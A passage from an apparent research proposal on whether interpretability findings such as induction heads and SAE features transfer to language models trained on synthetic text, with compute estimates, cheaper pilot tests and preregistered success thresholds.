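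That speed is optimistic. *It's All Training* reports that training a model with 594 million parameters on 158.3 billion tokens took 843 H100-hours. The same formula gives a speed of only about $1.9\times10^{14}$ operations a second per H100, partly because it leaves out some of attention's computation. At this speed, the fifteen runs would take about 13,400 H100-hours.

Generating the text could take more compute than training the models. Pleias spent about 6,140 H100-hours producing the final version of SYNTH, which has almost 80 billion tokens. At that rate, each corpus of 100 billion tokens would take about 7,700 H100-hours, and the four synthetic corpora about 31,000. Smaller generators would considerably reduce the compute needed for rewriting, where Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from using generators above 1 billion parameters for most prompts. Writing text from scratch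 probably needs a larger generator, because the generator has to supply the facts.

The interpretability work takes little compute by comparison. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia processor, to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, the 45 SAEs would take about 540 hours.

### Cheaper tests

Some of the necessary models already exist. Pleias has released its 600-million-parameter SYNTH model, which researchers could check for induction heads in an afternoon. If Pleias also released the two matching models, researchers could compare all three without training new ones. With only one model per corpus, however, they could not tell whether a difference came from the corpus or the random seed. The corpora also differ in subject matter, language and repetition. Kang and colleagues' models would be better matched in content, if their checkpoints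 still exist.

Continued pretraining, as in Gupte and colleagues' study, takes little compute and can be repeated with several seeds. But it has the same limitation as the fine-tuning comparisons, because the models first learned from human text.

Researchers could also attach a synthetically trained model to an existing feature dictionary. Ognev and colleagues have shown that this works for models they had left out of the dictionary. If the dictionary fit the SYNTH model poorly on both web pages and SYNTH text, that would suggest the model's features are unusual. Rare features and circuits would remain untested even if the fit were good.

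A pilot test of induction heads could use very small models, because these heads responded to Chen and colleagues' inserted text at all four model sizes. Such models may be a worse guide to the other findings, given Li and Zou's results on larger student models.

### Predictions to fix in advance

With five structures, three corpora and several kinds of test text, the researchers will be able to find a comparison that supports almost any view, so they should publish their criteria before training. The thresholds below are matters of judgement and apply to the 95% interval for $T$ between web-trained and synthetically trained models at equal loss.

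| Outcome | Induction heads and task circuit | Facts and rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Whole interval above 0.8 | Whole interval above 0.8 |
| Partial transfer | Whole interval above 0.8 | Whole interval below 0.8 for at least one |
| Failure | Whole interval below 0.5 for at least one | Any result |

Other combinations would be inconclusive. For instance, an interval from 0.4 to 1.1 would not support persistence merely because it includes 1. Probes and steering directions should be judged separately from mechanisms, since they can fail on a new model that has the same mechanisms.

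If the theoretical arguments about lost rare content are right, findings should transfer partially, with larger losses when the training text is generated from scratch than when it is rewritten. The lost concepts should be those that were rarer in the generated text than in the web pages, according to counts made before training. If equally common concepts disappeared too, lower frequency could not be the explanation. The clearest sign of failure would be a synthetically trained model that uses its context as well as the web-trained models do but has no induction heads, provided that the test for induction heads had already found them in every web-trained model.

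Including a second teacher tests how far these results generalise. If students of the two teachers resemble each other as closely as students of the same teacher do, but differ from the web-trained models, the difference probably comes from generated text in general. If the two teachers' students differ from each other as much as from the web-trained models, interpretability researchers would have to recheck their findings for each new teacher.
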